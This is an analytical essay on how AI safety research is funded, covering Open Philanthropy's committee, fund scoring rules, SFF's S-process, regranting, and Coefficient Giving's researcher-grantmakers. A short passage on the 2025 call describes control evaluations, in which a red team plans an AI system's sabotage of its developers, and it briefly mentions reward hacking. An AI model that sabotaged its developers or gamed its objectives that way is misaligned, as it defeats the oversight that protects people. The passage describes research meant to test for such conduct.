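The published explanations of these two grants were much shorter than those of 2016 and 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure. It reported no new technical assessment with either grant, although in 2016 it had expected to look at MIRI in more depth after two years. The explanations don't show why the yearly sum tripled.

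The vote therefore gave MIRI and its critics much less to argue with. Soares had been able to answer the 2016 reviewers point by point, but an average contains no arguments to answer. It also doesn't show how closely the judges agreed. An average of $7.7 million could mean that every member wanted to give roughly that amount, or that half wanted to give twice as much and half wanted to give nothing.

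In return, Open Philanthropy hoped to make its judgements less idiosyncratic. How well this works depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* members has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If five committee members make unrelated errors, their average estimate is off by less than half as much as one member's would be. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the average is off by more than three-quarters as much. Open Philanthropy called the committee's members "a small set of close-in people", and they talked before voting, so their errors were probably related.

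Because the committee's members are unnamed, outsiders cannot apply the three tests to them. Open Philanthropy says it chose people who knew the organisations, but such people do not necessarily know the research. The committee also set the size of $7.5 million in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records another $1,593,333 for Ought, which studied factored cognition (solving a hard problem by breaking it into small parts). The members probably did not all have a home field close to both Ought's experiments and MIRI's mathematics. They were better placed to judge how much more money each organisation could use.

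Open Philanthropy said it did not understand its grantees' strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee them as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had been deeper than they were. A donor who took the 2020 grant as a technical endorsement of MIRI would have made this mistake. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and replaced it with two staff teams.

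### Scores from part-time managers

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations, and part-time managers, some of them researchers, decide who should receive them. The fund also publishes reasons for its grants. When it awarded MIRI $100,000 in 2020, MIRI told its readers to expect the fund's reasoning within a couple of weeks.

A team that had made grants under the fund also runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. *Our grantmaking process* describes how this second fund scores applications. One manager, the principal investigator, studies the application, writes an assessment of it and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, which it says is likely to be between 2.5 and 3.

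Under this rule, an application fails if one manager scores it 5 and two score it 0, because the average is only 1.7. Scores of 5, 5 and −3 average 2.3, which is also too low, so one manager who thinks a project harmful can block it even if two others think it excellent. Members of Open Philanthropy's committee had no equivalent power, because a vote to give nothing could mean either indifference or alarm. The fund's managers let a single opponent block a grant because they worry that some grants could speed up AI development or help a company make a dangerous system look safe.

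The scores are less independent than they appear, since the other managers can read the investigator's assessment first. A manager who knows little about the subject has good reason to defer to it, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the investigator's own field is close to the applicant's. The managers make the technical judgements themselves. They send approved grants to other reviewers for checks outside their expertise, mainly on charity law, and almost all of the grants pass.

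In one published rationale, the fund managers acknowledge their uncertainty. They were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, at a time when other funders were sceptical of explaining technical ideas to the public outside academic papers and dense blog posts. They made the first grant partly to find out whether the videos would work. They now consider it one of their better grants because the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of people, though this is their own assessment. This kind of test works best when the result is easy to see, and an audience is much easier to count than progress in agent foundations.

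### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype, and sometimes for other donors. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the process to Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for simulation. The donors agree on a group of recommenders, usually six, who read applications and enter their judgements in an app over a series of meetings. The donors make the final decisions.

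For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much one more dollar would be worth at each level of funding, rather than voting for a sum. Recommenders usually set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. The curve must never rise as funding increases.

A hypothetical recommender has $300,000 to allocate between two groups, A and B. The recommender values the first dollar to A at 1.0 and the first dollar to B at 0.5, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly, reaching zero when a group has received $400,000. The first $200,000 goes to A, whose next dollar is then worth 0.5, the same as B's first. B's value falls half as fast as A's, so B then gets two dollars for every one that A gets. The remaining $100,000 is split into about $33,000 for A and $67,000 for B.

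The final amounts, *a* and *b*, in thousands of dollars, satisfy two equations:

1 − *a*/400 = 0.5(1 − *b*/400) and *a* + *b* = 300.

The solution gives about $233,000 to A and $67,000 to B. The next dollar to either would then be worth about 0.42, so in the recommender's own judgment, moving money between them would not improve the result.

The answer depends heavily on how much each group says it could use. If A persuades the recommender that it could put $800,000 to some use, its line falls half as steeply. Its next dollar is then still worth 0.625 after it has received all $300,000, so B gets nothing, even though nobody's opinion of either group's quality has changed. Applicants therefore have an incentive to present ambitious plans, and a recommender without technical knowledge of the work may find it hard to tell whether the extra money would be useful.

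### Putting the recommenders together

The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the donor values letting each one allocate another dollar. The simulation then hands out money about $1,000 at a time. Each amount goes to the recommender the donor most wants to fund next, and then to the applicant that recommender values most. Each grant also moves the applicant along the other recommenders' curves.

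Suppose a second recommender also has $300,000, thinks A is worthless, and values B's first dollar at 1.0, with the value falling to zero at $400,000. If the two recommenders worked separately, A would receive $233,000 and B $367,000. In the simulation, they take turns. The first recommender sees the second's money going to B and never finds B more valuable than A, so each group receives $300,000. Sharing information therefore gives A $67,000 more, even though the second recommender thinks A is worthless.

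The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that the system generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who object to a grant can try to persuade their colleagues in the meetings or publicly disendorse it. In 2024 two recommenders disendorsed a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, but the recommendation stayed on the list. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a score of −5 from either of them might have blocked it.

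Since 2024 the fund has also simulated an extra recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It has added two specialised panels, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, to the main one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each recommendation by track. The table compares MIRI with FAR AI, another AI safety nonprofit.

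| | Recommenders | All applicants | MIRI | FAR AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $14.97 million | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $13.99 million | $1,561,000 | $10,000 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1.80 million | $0 | $170,000 |
| Simulated average | none | $3.58 million | $0 | $676,000 |

About 97 per cent of MIRI's recommended $1,607,000 came from a panel of three people. Most of FAR AI's money came from the simulated average, which suggests broader but milder support. The zeros are harder to interpret, because by the time the simulated average had money to give, MIRI may already have had so much from the Freedom Track that another dollar looked less valuable. Most of MIRI's money, $1,392,000, was a pledge to match other people's donations.

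The totals also depended heavily on the donor's judgement of the recommenders. Tallinn's money amounted to about $4.7 million per recommender in the Freedom Track, $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. The fund had expected the whole Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million. Tallinn could have a large effect on MIRI's grant by choosing whom to trust, without assessing its research himself.

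The recommenders come from many fields. The six named in 2024 included Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger; Benjamin Todd, co-founder of a careers advice charity; and Irene Solaiman, who works on AI policy. None of the six was known mainly for technical alignment research, although another six recommenders stayed anonymous. In 2025 the Main Track included Soares and his MIRI colleague Malo Bourgon. Recommenders disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether to exclude them from a decision. If the others excluded Soares and Bourgon from the decision on MIRI, as seems likely, the panel lost the two members who knew the most about it. Open Philanthropy had faced the same difficulty in its 2016 review.

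The app includes a disagreement matrix, which shows where the recommenders' valuations differ most. In the comments on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, someone familiar with the app explained that recommenders use the matrix to decide what to discuss in their meetings. They have little time and many applications, so it makes sense to start with those where discussion might change the funding. Two recommenders may find that one of them has read the applicant's papers while the other is relying on reputation, and revise their curves. But the matrix can't show which of them is right, and it doesn't flag an application that all the recommenders misunderstand in the same way.

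The curves preserve more information than the committee's votes did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used them to simulate how the recommenders would have spent more money. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received another $220,000 from an extra $5 million, or $1,210,000 from an extra $15 million. The figures for MIRI were $30,000 and $160,000. Other donors can use these results as a guide without running their own review, though recommenders have little reason to be careful about parts of a curve they don't expect money to reach.

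### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals their own budgets, and each can make grants without a panel's approval. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a large regranting programme in 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. Manifund, a website where people post projects that need money, has a smaller one.

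The argument for regranting is that it lets people with relevant knowledge make the grants themselves. A researcher may know from years of working alongside someone that the person is good, or may have a sense of which problems matter that is hard to put into words. A committee or an outside reviewer can use such knowledge only if somebody manages to explain it, which Soares had found very hard to do with Dewey. A regrantor can act on it directly, and if the grant is in the regrantor's own field, no expertise has to be referred.

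The funder still has to choose the regrantors. The forum review just mentioned criticises Manifund's choices as very uneven in quality, and as favouring well-known people over people with a sound account of how to reduce the risk. Its author objected to a regrantor who had started a company to automate the economy, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a well-known writer on AI who went on to run an investment fund. Someone replying for Manifund disagreed about both, and said that critics should look at regrantors' grants instead of their general reputation. That standard is fair but was hard to apply here, because according to the reply the first had made no grants and Aschenbrenner had made only one. The critic wanted to know what had come of $400,000 that Aschenbrenner had given two years earlier.

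The two sides agreed more about how active the regrantors were. The critic admired the technical understanding of several regrantors, including Richard Ngo, but noted that they seldom made grants. Manifund's defender also wished that regrantors were more active, and said that they made many of their grants in the last months of the year, as the programme was ending. People with current knowledge of a field usually have their own research to do, so an applicant may wait months without anyone who has a budget reading the proposal. A fund manager or program officer at least has a duty to answer. The critic suggested sending each regrantor a regular digest of projects that matched their interests.

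The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individual budgets to people it calls speculators, who can make quick grants before a round has finished. The fund adjusts their budgets afterwards, which gives them an incentive to predict what the recommenders will favour, even though they don't know who the recommenders will be.

Speculators and recommenders can value the same work very differently. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory received $480,000 from speculators, but the recommenders later valued it at only $32,000. The laboratory was still due the larger sum, because a recommendation does not reduce an earlier speculation grant. Such differences totaled $0.85 million across that round. In each case, the speculators may have been mistaken or may have known something that the recommenders did not. The budget adjustments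 don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they reward agreement with the recommenders rather than the success of the research.

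## Researchers hired as grantmakers, 2024 to 2026

Dewey and two colleagues left Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work in 2021. For a time nobody was in sole charge of these grants, and Karnofsky handled the larger ones. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, began making grants in late 2022 and spent her first months helping groups that had lost funding when FTX collapsed. She then started to hire, and more of the team's grantmakers came from AI safety research.

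Jake Mendel is the best-documented example. According to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*, he studied physics and mathematics at Cambridge, worked on pandemic modelling, and was a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, before joining the funder in November 2024. A year later, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), he called his earlier self about as "research archetype" as people get and said he had spent most of his time on theoretical mathematics.

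Mendel reported that the team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would pass $140 million in 2025, with three people investigating the grants. Alexander Berger later gave slightly higher totals in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), with $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, the latter across more than 200 grants.

That is about 67 grants for each investigator. Somebody who worked 2,000 hours a year only on grants could give each one 30 hours. The real average was probably much lower, because the team had grown during the year and Mendel spent most of his time on other things. By comparison, Dewey had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone. The comparison is rough, because many of the 2025 grants were small and simple. Still, a grantmaker with so little time for each proposal depends heavily on what they already know.

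Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. These figures also include security and training new people, so they are not comparable with the technical team's $157 million.

The team's size in late 2026 is less clear. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for people applying to train with the team, lists two program officers, Mendel and Max Nadeau, along with a chief of staff and an operations associate. Nadeau had done research on the robustness and interpretability of machine-learning systems. The page lists only mentors, and a third grantmaker, Matt MacDermott, worked with Mendel on recommending more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory.

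### Who gets hired

Mendel wrote that the team wanted people who could succeed in a research career. Most such people would rather do research. Knowing the field and the people in it also helps, but those who do are usually settled in other jobs. Some strong researchers who apply are unsuitable because the job calls for skills that matter less in research.

When Open Philanthropy offered Mendel the job, it told him he was the only candidate still being considered. In late 2025 the team hoped to hire three or four more people but doubted it would find them. It was prepared to lower its hiring standard a little, but feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. Mendel conceded that this might be the wrong trade-off. He was writing to attract applicants, so he had an incentive to stress how much each applicant mattered.

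Pay is another obstacle. Berger wrote that some candidates see safety work at a large AI company as comparably useful, and that they could earn millions of dollars a year there. Coefficient Giving was considering raising its pay but did not intend to match the companies.

The research standard applies only to the technical team. When Coefficient Giving hired for five other teams in spring 2026, including AI governance and biosecurity, it told applicants that most roles did not require deep technical expertise. In Collins's terms, the technical team wanted contributory expertise, or at least the capacity for it, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had got most of this expertise from advisors.

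### Asking for proposals

Mendel spent most of his time soliciting and improving proposals by writing public calls, pitching research agendas to promising researchers, and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. This is active grantmaking, in which the funder seeks out or designs projects. He thought outsiders mistakenly saw his job as sorting through applications.

Mendel's main example began when Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel talked to him several times and encouraged him to plan something larger. After more conversations, some with Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave the two of them a $1 million grant to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. Mendel was reasonably excited about it as a defensive technology and as a way to limit reward hacking,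 in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem. Mendel reports that it was the first company of its kind to enter Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups, and that it then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without his grant.

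This is good evidence that a grantmaker can change what a researcher attempts. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, and the founders have reason to speak generously of an early backer. But the case shows what kind of judgement the job now required. A generalist could have approved $10,000 for computing based on a reference, but increasing the request a hundredfold required a view of how far verification could go, and the application itself was little help with that.

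In September 2026 Coefficient Giving extended this approach with *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

### The 2025 call as a technical judgement

Open Philanthropy made many of its technical decisions for 2025 before any applications arrived. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. It was willing to fund work outside the list but gave priority to work within it.

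Applicants first sent 300 words. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough, because Open Philanthropy's detailed guide (2025) set out what counted as useful work in each area.

One area was unlearning, in which researchers try to remove dangerous information, such as virology, from a language model. Many methods only stop the model from repeating the information, so Open Philanthropy required a demanding test. In the version it recommended, an adversary receives the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and some of the facts that the method was supposed to erase, then tries to recover the remaining facts by any means, including further training. If the adversary recovers them, the method had not erased them. Proposals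 to measure only whether the model declined to answer were ineligible.

Another was control evaluations, which test whether an AI system would succeed if it tried to sabotage its developers. One team builds safeguards and tries to get useful work from the system. A second team plans the system's attacks and tries to do harm before the first team shuts the system down. A proposal had to include both teams, as well as tasks that resembled valuable real work and gave a malicious system a chance to do harm.

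Criteria this specific make it harder to relabel an existing project as a new one, a practice that had worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 competition. Applicants who try this have to change the experiment, not just the introduction. But if the person who wrote the criteria has misunderstood an area, every proposal in that area will reflect the mistake, and researchers who disagree may never apply.

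Open Philanthropy wrote that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were the most important. It had drawn up the list "in consultation with our technical advisors". The advisors had judged finished papers in 2016, and by 2025 they were helping to decide what researchers should propose.

The MATS training page describes how the team writes such calls. Writing a section usually involves a long literature review and asking many people outside the organisation for their opinions, and a trainee may write one under a mentor's guidance. Collins and Evans would trust the conversations more than the reading.

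### Where the evaluators doubted themselves

The three areas with a high bar were language models built to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. The conceptual area included basic research on the nature of agency, which is close to agent foundations. For all three, Open Philanthropy warned that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals", and it advised applicants to pick another area if they had a choice.

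Few funders publish such an admission, which amounts to saying that the evaluators' home fields are too far from these areas for their experience to carry over. Open Philanthropy also gave a reason unrelated to its staff. It thought that the first two subjects had long appealed to researchers more than their results justified, and that the third had failed to make clear progress.

An evaluator who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will also have trouble telling which are excellent, so raising the bar does not make up for a lack of expertise. Such an evaluator will tend to rely on signs that an outsider can read, and Open Philanthropy's criteria reflected this. In the favourite areas they mostly concerned the experiment, such as how much access an attacker must have to the model, while for conceptual work they concerned the applicant, who needed deep engagement with earlier arguments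 and a record of clear writing on complex topics. Applicants with a new approach to superintelligence needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and had to argue that the central problems were tractable. Open Philanthropy was also willing to consider planning grants of three or six months, which would give it more to judge.

Berger credits the call with helping to more than triple the team's giving. He says more capable AI had made safety experiments easier, so money and people had become scarcer than useful lines of research. This is a technical judgement, and it is contested because it assumes the existing lines of research are useful.

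Other funders have also begun with an agenda. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists the year's research questions, "informed by experts in academia, industry, and nonprofits". Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals that don't match any question exactly if they clearly advance the scientific aim of a section of the agenda.

### Too few grantmakers

A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He had spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He put the number at perhaps 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders, advisors and people in neighbouring roles. He expected the smaller group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million each.

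He had seen plausible proposals rejected, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says there are too few grantmakers. It puts total philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, and suggests the field could receive that much every year once donors from the AI companies start giving in earnest.

Someone who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was not convinced by the shortage of grantmakers, and pointed out that the fund's temporary recommenders move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The recommender argued that either they do this badly and the fund should stop, or the work isn't so hard that a large foundation must leave money unspent. The recommender could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

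The head of Coefficient Giving's governance team replied that an organisation may want money from other sources, may have a use for more money that falls below his team's standard, or may be waiting its turn for a renewal. He also said his team was moving from answering applications towards creating organisations, which takes far more time per dollar. Coefficient Giving had closed its governance call for proposals to free staff for this more active grantmaking. The shortage is therefore partly a result of that choice.

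### Breadth and deference

The departing grantmaker's description of the job doesn't fit easily with the technical team's hiring standard. He recommended the job to people who prefer breadth to depth and judge people well. He advised anyone who wants to spend six months on a single research question to look elsewhere, because a grantmaker's remit is usually broad and "you'll have to defer a decent amount". He worked on policy, where no one discipline is central, but Mendel's team faced the same pressure to defer, with three investigators for 21 areas. Hiring researchers gives a team depth in a few areas, but it still has to ask others about the rest.

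Senior staff also defer to grantmakers. The same grantmaker disputed the idea that the best grants are obvious. He said they may look obvious to someone who has spent months on a subject, but not to a chief executive who has to approve them and has many other responsibilities. He thought a large part of the job was explaining good proposals to senior colleagues and arguing for them. Berger, for instance, spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed.

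On Collins's account of delegation, a senior colleague in this position can properly decide how much risk the foundation should take, but has to accept the investigator's technical verdict, which may itself have come from researchers. If the researchers are wrong, the approver is unlikely to notice. The approver can still catch a missing reference, a conflict of interest or a write-up that admits no weaknesses, which takes experience with people and proposals rather than neural networks.

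By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had reduced this second layer, so that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. The aim was to bring decisions closer to the people who knew most about them. This fits with hiring researchers, since a long chain of approval adds little when each person in it knows less than the one before. It also makes the outcome depend more on a single investigator, which Open Philanthropy's 2019 committee had tried to avoid.

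The new procedure could be quick. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute he was setting up. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Astral Codex Ten reported that the institute hoped to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027.

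In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned a full technical review before giving MIRI $500,000. The decision to fund Tsimerman took twelve days. That may be enough time to establish that Tsimerman can judge and attract mathematicians, since a Fields Medal is strong evidence of both. Whether their mathematics will make AI safer is a separate question, much the same one that Dewey had to consider about MIRI's. On that question the funder is betting on its grantees' referred expertise as well as its own.

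### Funders that put researchers in charge

Some public funders deliberately give researchers this authority. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency appoints scientists and engineers as programme directors for a limited term, and each develops a research programme and chooses its projects. LIGO had a similar arrangement, in which the person who chose the direction also faced the consequences.

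The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own researchers, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. With new money from companies and other governments, the fund had grown to more than £27 million. The projects cover economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and the theory of computation. No small group of AI researchers works close to all of these fields, so the institute still has to consult others or judge some proposals outside its researchers' own fields.

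Research laboratories also have limited capacity to evaluate candidates for grants. Open Philanthropy gave the laboratory FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. In *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI explains that this limit is why it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong record. Its staff know the science, but reading proposals takes time away from their research.

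OpenAI, which had received Open Philanthropy's $30 million in 2017, now gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and left the selection to the institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company saying its money would not "influence the existing process". This is sensible, since OpenAI has an interest in which problems researchers find. OpenAI also argued that outsiders should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working, which its own staff have less reason to do.

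Much larger sums may come from people who work at AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted that Anthropic had gone public, which allows its employees to sell shares and donate the proceeds. He counted employees of the leading companies and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation among the field's main sources of money, and asked what would happen to the field if the companies lost most of their value. Many of these donors have the technical background to study proposals, but few will have the time. By spring 2026, Coefficient Giving was already advising dozens of other AI safety funders. If new donors follow the advice of the same few grantmakers, the field will gain money but few independent opinions, and the donors' mistakes will be as closely correlated as a committee's.

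### The criticism about strategy

Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, argued that AI safety grantmaking lacked a plan. She was developing a course for new grantmakers and had talked with staff at major funders. As far as she could tell, none of them had an explicit, written, high-level strategy to evaluate proposals against. She wanted Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, to hire full-time strategists to decide what success would look like, which steps it required, and which organisations were missing.

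Kim also thought that an applicant ordinarily has to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need, and show that they are the right person to run it. She proposed that funders publish detailed plans and then look for people to carry them out, so that a grantmaker would only have to judge whether an applicant was the right person for the project. Her model was the Institute for Progress, a think tank that pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, and does not expect the author to lead the project.

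No funder answered in the comments on her post. Mendel had already conceded part of the point in 2025, when he called the technical team's strategy "underdeveloped" and offered new recruits the chance to improve it. Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on such questions at Coefficient Giving, all left that year. Berger wrote that he increasingly needed researchers who could turn big-picture work into plans for grants.

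Berger's letter contains the beginnings of a defence, though it was published four months before Kim's article. He wrote that Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its bets across many possible futures. He wanted it to avoid becoming a "strategic" funder that believes it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost like subcontractors. A funder that supports any work that meets its standard can learn from people who know more than it does.

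The experience of Collins's team with its software firm supports Berger here, since nobody can fully specify the work on an unsolved research problem in advance either. A published plan would also just shift the need for technical judgement to whoever writes the plan. Kim's proposal seems better suited to projects whose purpose is easy to state, such as an organisation that grades AI companies on safety.

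Her criticism still applies to spreading bets. The 2025 call gave applicants a written standard for each area, but little argument for preferring one area to another. Without such an argument, an outsider can't tell whether an agenda was rejected on its merits or because nobody on the staff knew how to assess it.

### Mendel and the three tests

Mendel clearly passes the first test. His home field was the mathematical theory of machine learning, and he worked in it professionally until he became a grantmaker. Dewey also had a home field, but Mendel's is easier to identify.

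His own research is closer to some of the grants he judges than to others. A colleague credits him with more and better grants in interpretability and theory, the areas nearest to his own. Formal verification is fairly close to those areas, since it also consists of proving things about computation. Control research, which accounts for much of Redwood's reputation, is further from his work because its hard questions concern how to design a fair contest between attackers and defenders. The Redwood recommendation had two investigators, and a team can cover more fields than any one member if it assigns each proposal to the person who knows that field.

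The third test is whether Mendel speaks the language of the researchers he funds. He talks to them constantly, but they have a reason to flatter him that the physicists did not have with Collins, a sociologist. One critic, after three calls with Coefficient Giving, said its grantmakers find it hard to learn from the people they talk to because most of those people are asking for money. He believed that most of the grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, though he thought Mendel had a fair amount of it. He also blamed the researchers who do have this understanding. He said they are often bad at stating the experimenters' case in terms the experimenters would accept, so a grantmaker who favours experiments has little reason to trust them.

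Referred expertise can also go out of date. Mendel wrote that he did not expect to put his name on any papers in the foreseeable future. Talking to researchers can keep him fluent in the field's language, but his own experience of doing the work dates from 2024, and AI systems have changed a lot since. This was less of a problem for Barish at LIGO, because particle physicists' habits of working with invisible beams did not go out of date in two years.

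His role may have changed too. Coefficient Giving now lists him as Senior Program Officer for Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that plans for the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years, but MATS still lists him with the technical team. If he left the technical team entirely, it would have to look for another theorist among the few researchers willing to stop doing research.

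## Which research agendas were funded and which were not

The most direct evidence that a grantmaker's background affects which agendas get funded is a comment by one of Mendel's colleagues on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. The colleague wrote that without Mendel, the technical team would have made fewer and less impactful grants in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) and theory (roughly, mathematical work on how learning systems behave).

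The colleague gave three reasons. First, Mendel had contributed to those sections of the 2025 call, advised applicants and thought of projects the colleague would not have, so better proposals came in. Second, he could evaluate proposals faster and felt more comfortable defending them, so the team made more grants across more subjects. Third, he was better at telling which proposals were good. Only the third reason is judgement in the usual sense, while the first two mean that a grantmaker's home field can help an agenda before anyone compares proposals.

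The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size because nobody on it knew them. Mendel told readers that if they wished the team were funding something, there was a good chance the team had no time to think about it or lacked "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". Coefficient Giving's way of finding grants probably makes this worse. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors, it usually relies on its own research rather than applications, so staff may never consider an agenda that none of them knows.

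This testimony deserves some weight, because the colleague was admitting to being the weaker judge. But both writers were trying to recruit grantmakers, and neither gave figures. Interpretability was also growing quickly without Mendel. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from counts of grants, papers and events up to June 2026, estimates that interpretability papers rose from 257 in 2024 to 657 in 2025. The team would probably have made more interpretability grants that year even if it had hired someone else.

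Mendel added that Coefficient Giving had many generalist grantmakers but few technical specialists. On large grants he often worked with a generalist, who checked things like whether the organisation had a healthy board while he considered which research agendas were promising. This uses a specialist's time sensibly, but it leaves the choice among agendas to very few people.

A funder can also support an agenda that none of its staff specialize in, if they trust an outside specialist who favors it. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation that it made a $230,000 grant "primarily based on the recommendation of an external technical advisor". No such specialist favored agent foundations until 2017, when a machine-learning researcher praised logical induction.

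### Counting the money

If grantmakers' backgrounds matter this much, they should affect how much each agenda receives. The public funding data are not good enough to show clearly whether they do. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts 79 grants, worth $763.6 million, by research direction. Of that total, $83.6 million did not fit any one safety direction. The paper keeps venture capital, pledges and donors' annual totals separate, but counts some government programmes' announced budgets as grants.

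The table uses its figures, except for agent foundations, where the range comes from Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI.

| Agenda | Recorded money | Period | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | All years | Includes large government programmes |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | Nearly all 2024–2025 | Mostly government budgets |
| AI control | $32.0 million, to Redwood Research | 2021–2023 | Most of it came before Redwood had a control agenda |
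| Governance | $18.4 million | 2023 only | One year, not a total |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | All years | Much too low |
| Agent foundations | $0.5 million to $14.6 million | 2016–2020 | Depends on how one classes general support |

The interpretability figure is too low, because a single grant exceeds the supposed total for the whole agenda. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University $1,095,017 over two years to study the inside of language models, according to *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*. It had already given the same laboratory $562,128 in November 2022. With the Leap Labs grant, the total is at least $1.89 million.

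*A Genealogy of AI Safety* calculates that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its funding would predict. Changing only the funding figure, to $1.89 million, reduces this ratio to about 20. The real ratio must be lower still, since the dataset has 79 grants from all funders in all years, and Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 in 2025 alone.

The figure for control research has a different fault. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million in 2022. Redwood had a formal control agenda by 2023, but it received $26.7 million of this funding before that year. Classifying old grants by what the recipient later became known for makes funders look more far-sighted than they were.

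The measured growth in governance spending depends heavily on the starting year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports a 46-fold rise, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But in 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University, so a comparison starting that year would give a very different result.

The table has no separate row for theory. Open Philanthropy's public list of grants includes one, with no amount given, to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes to solve. People might disagree about whether to class that grant as theory or as general alignment research.

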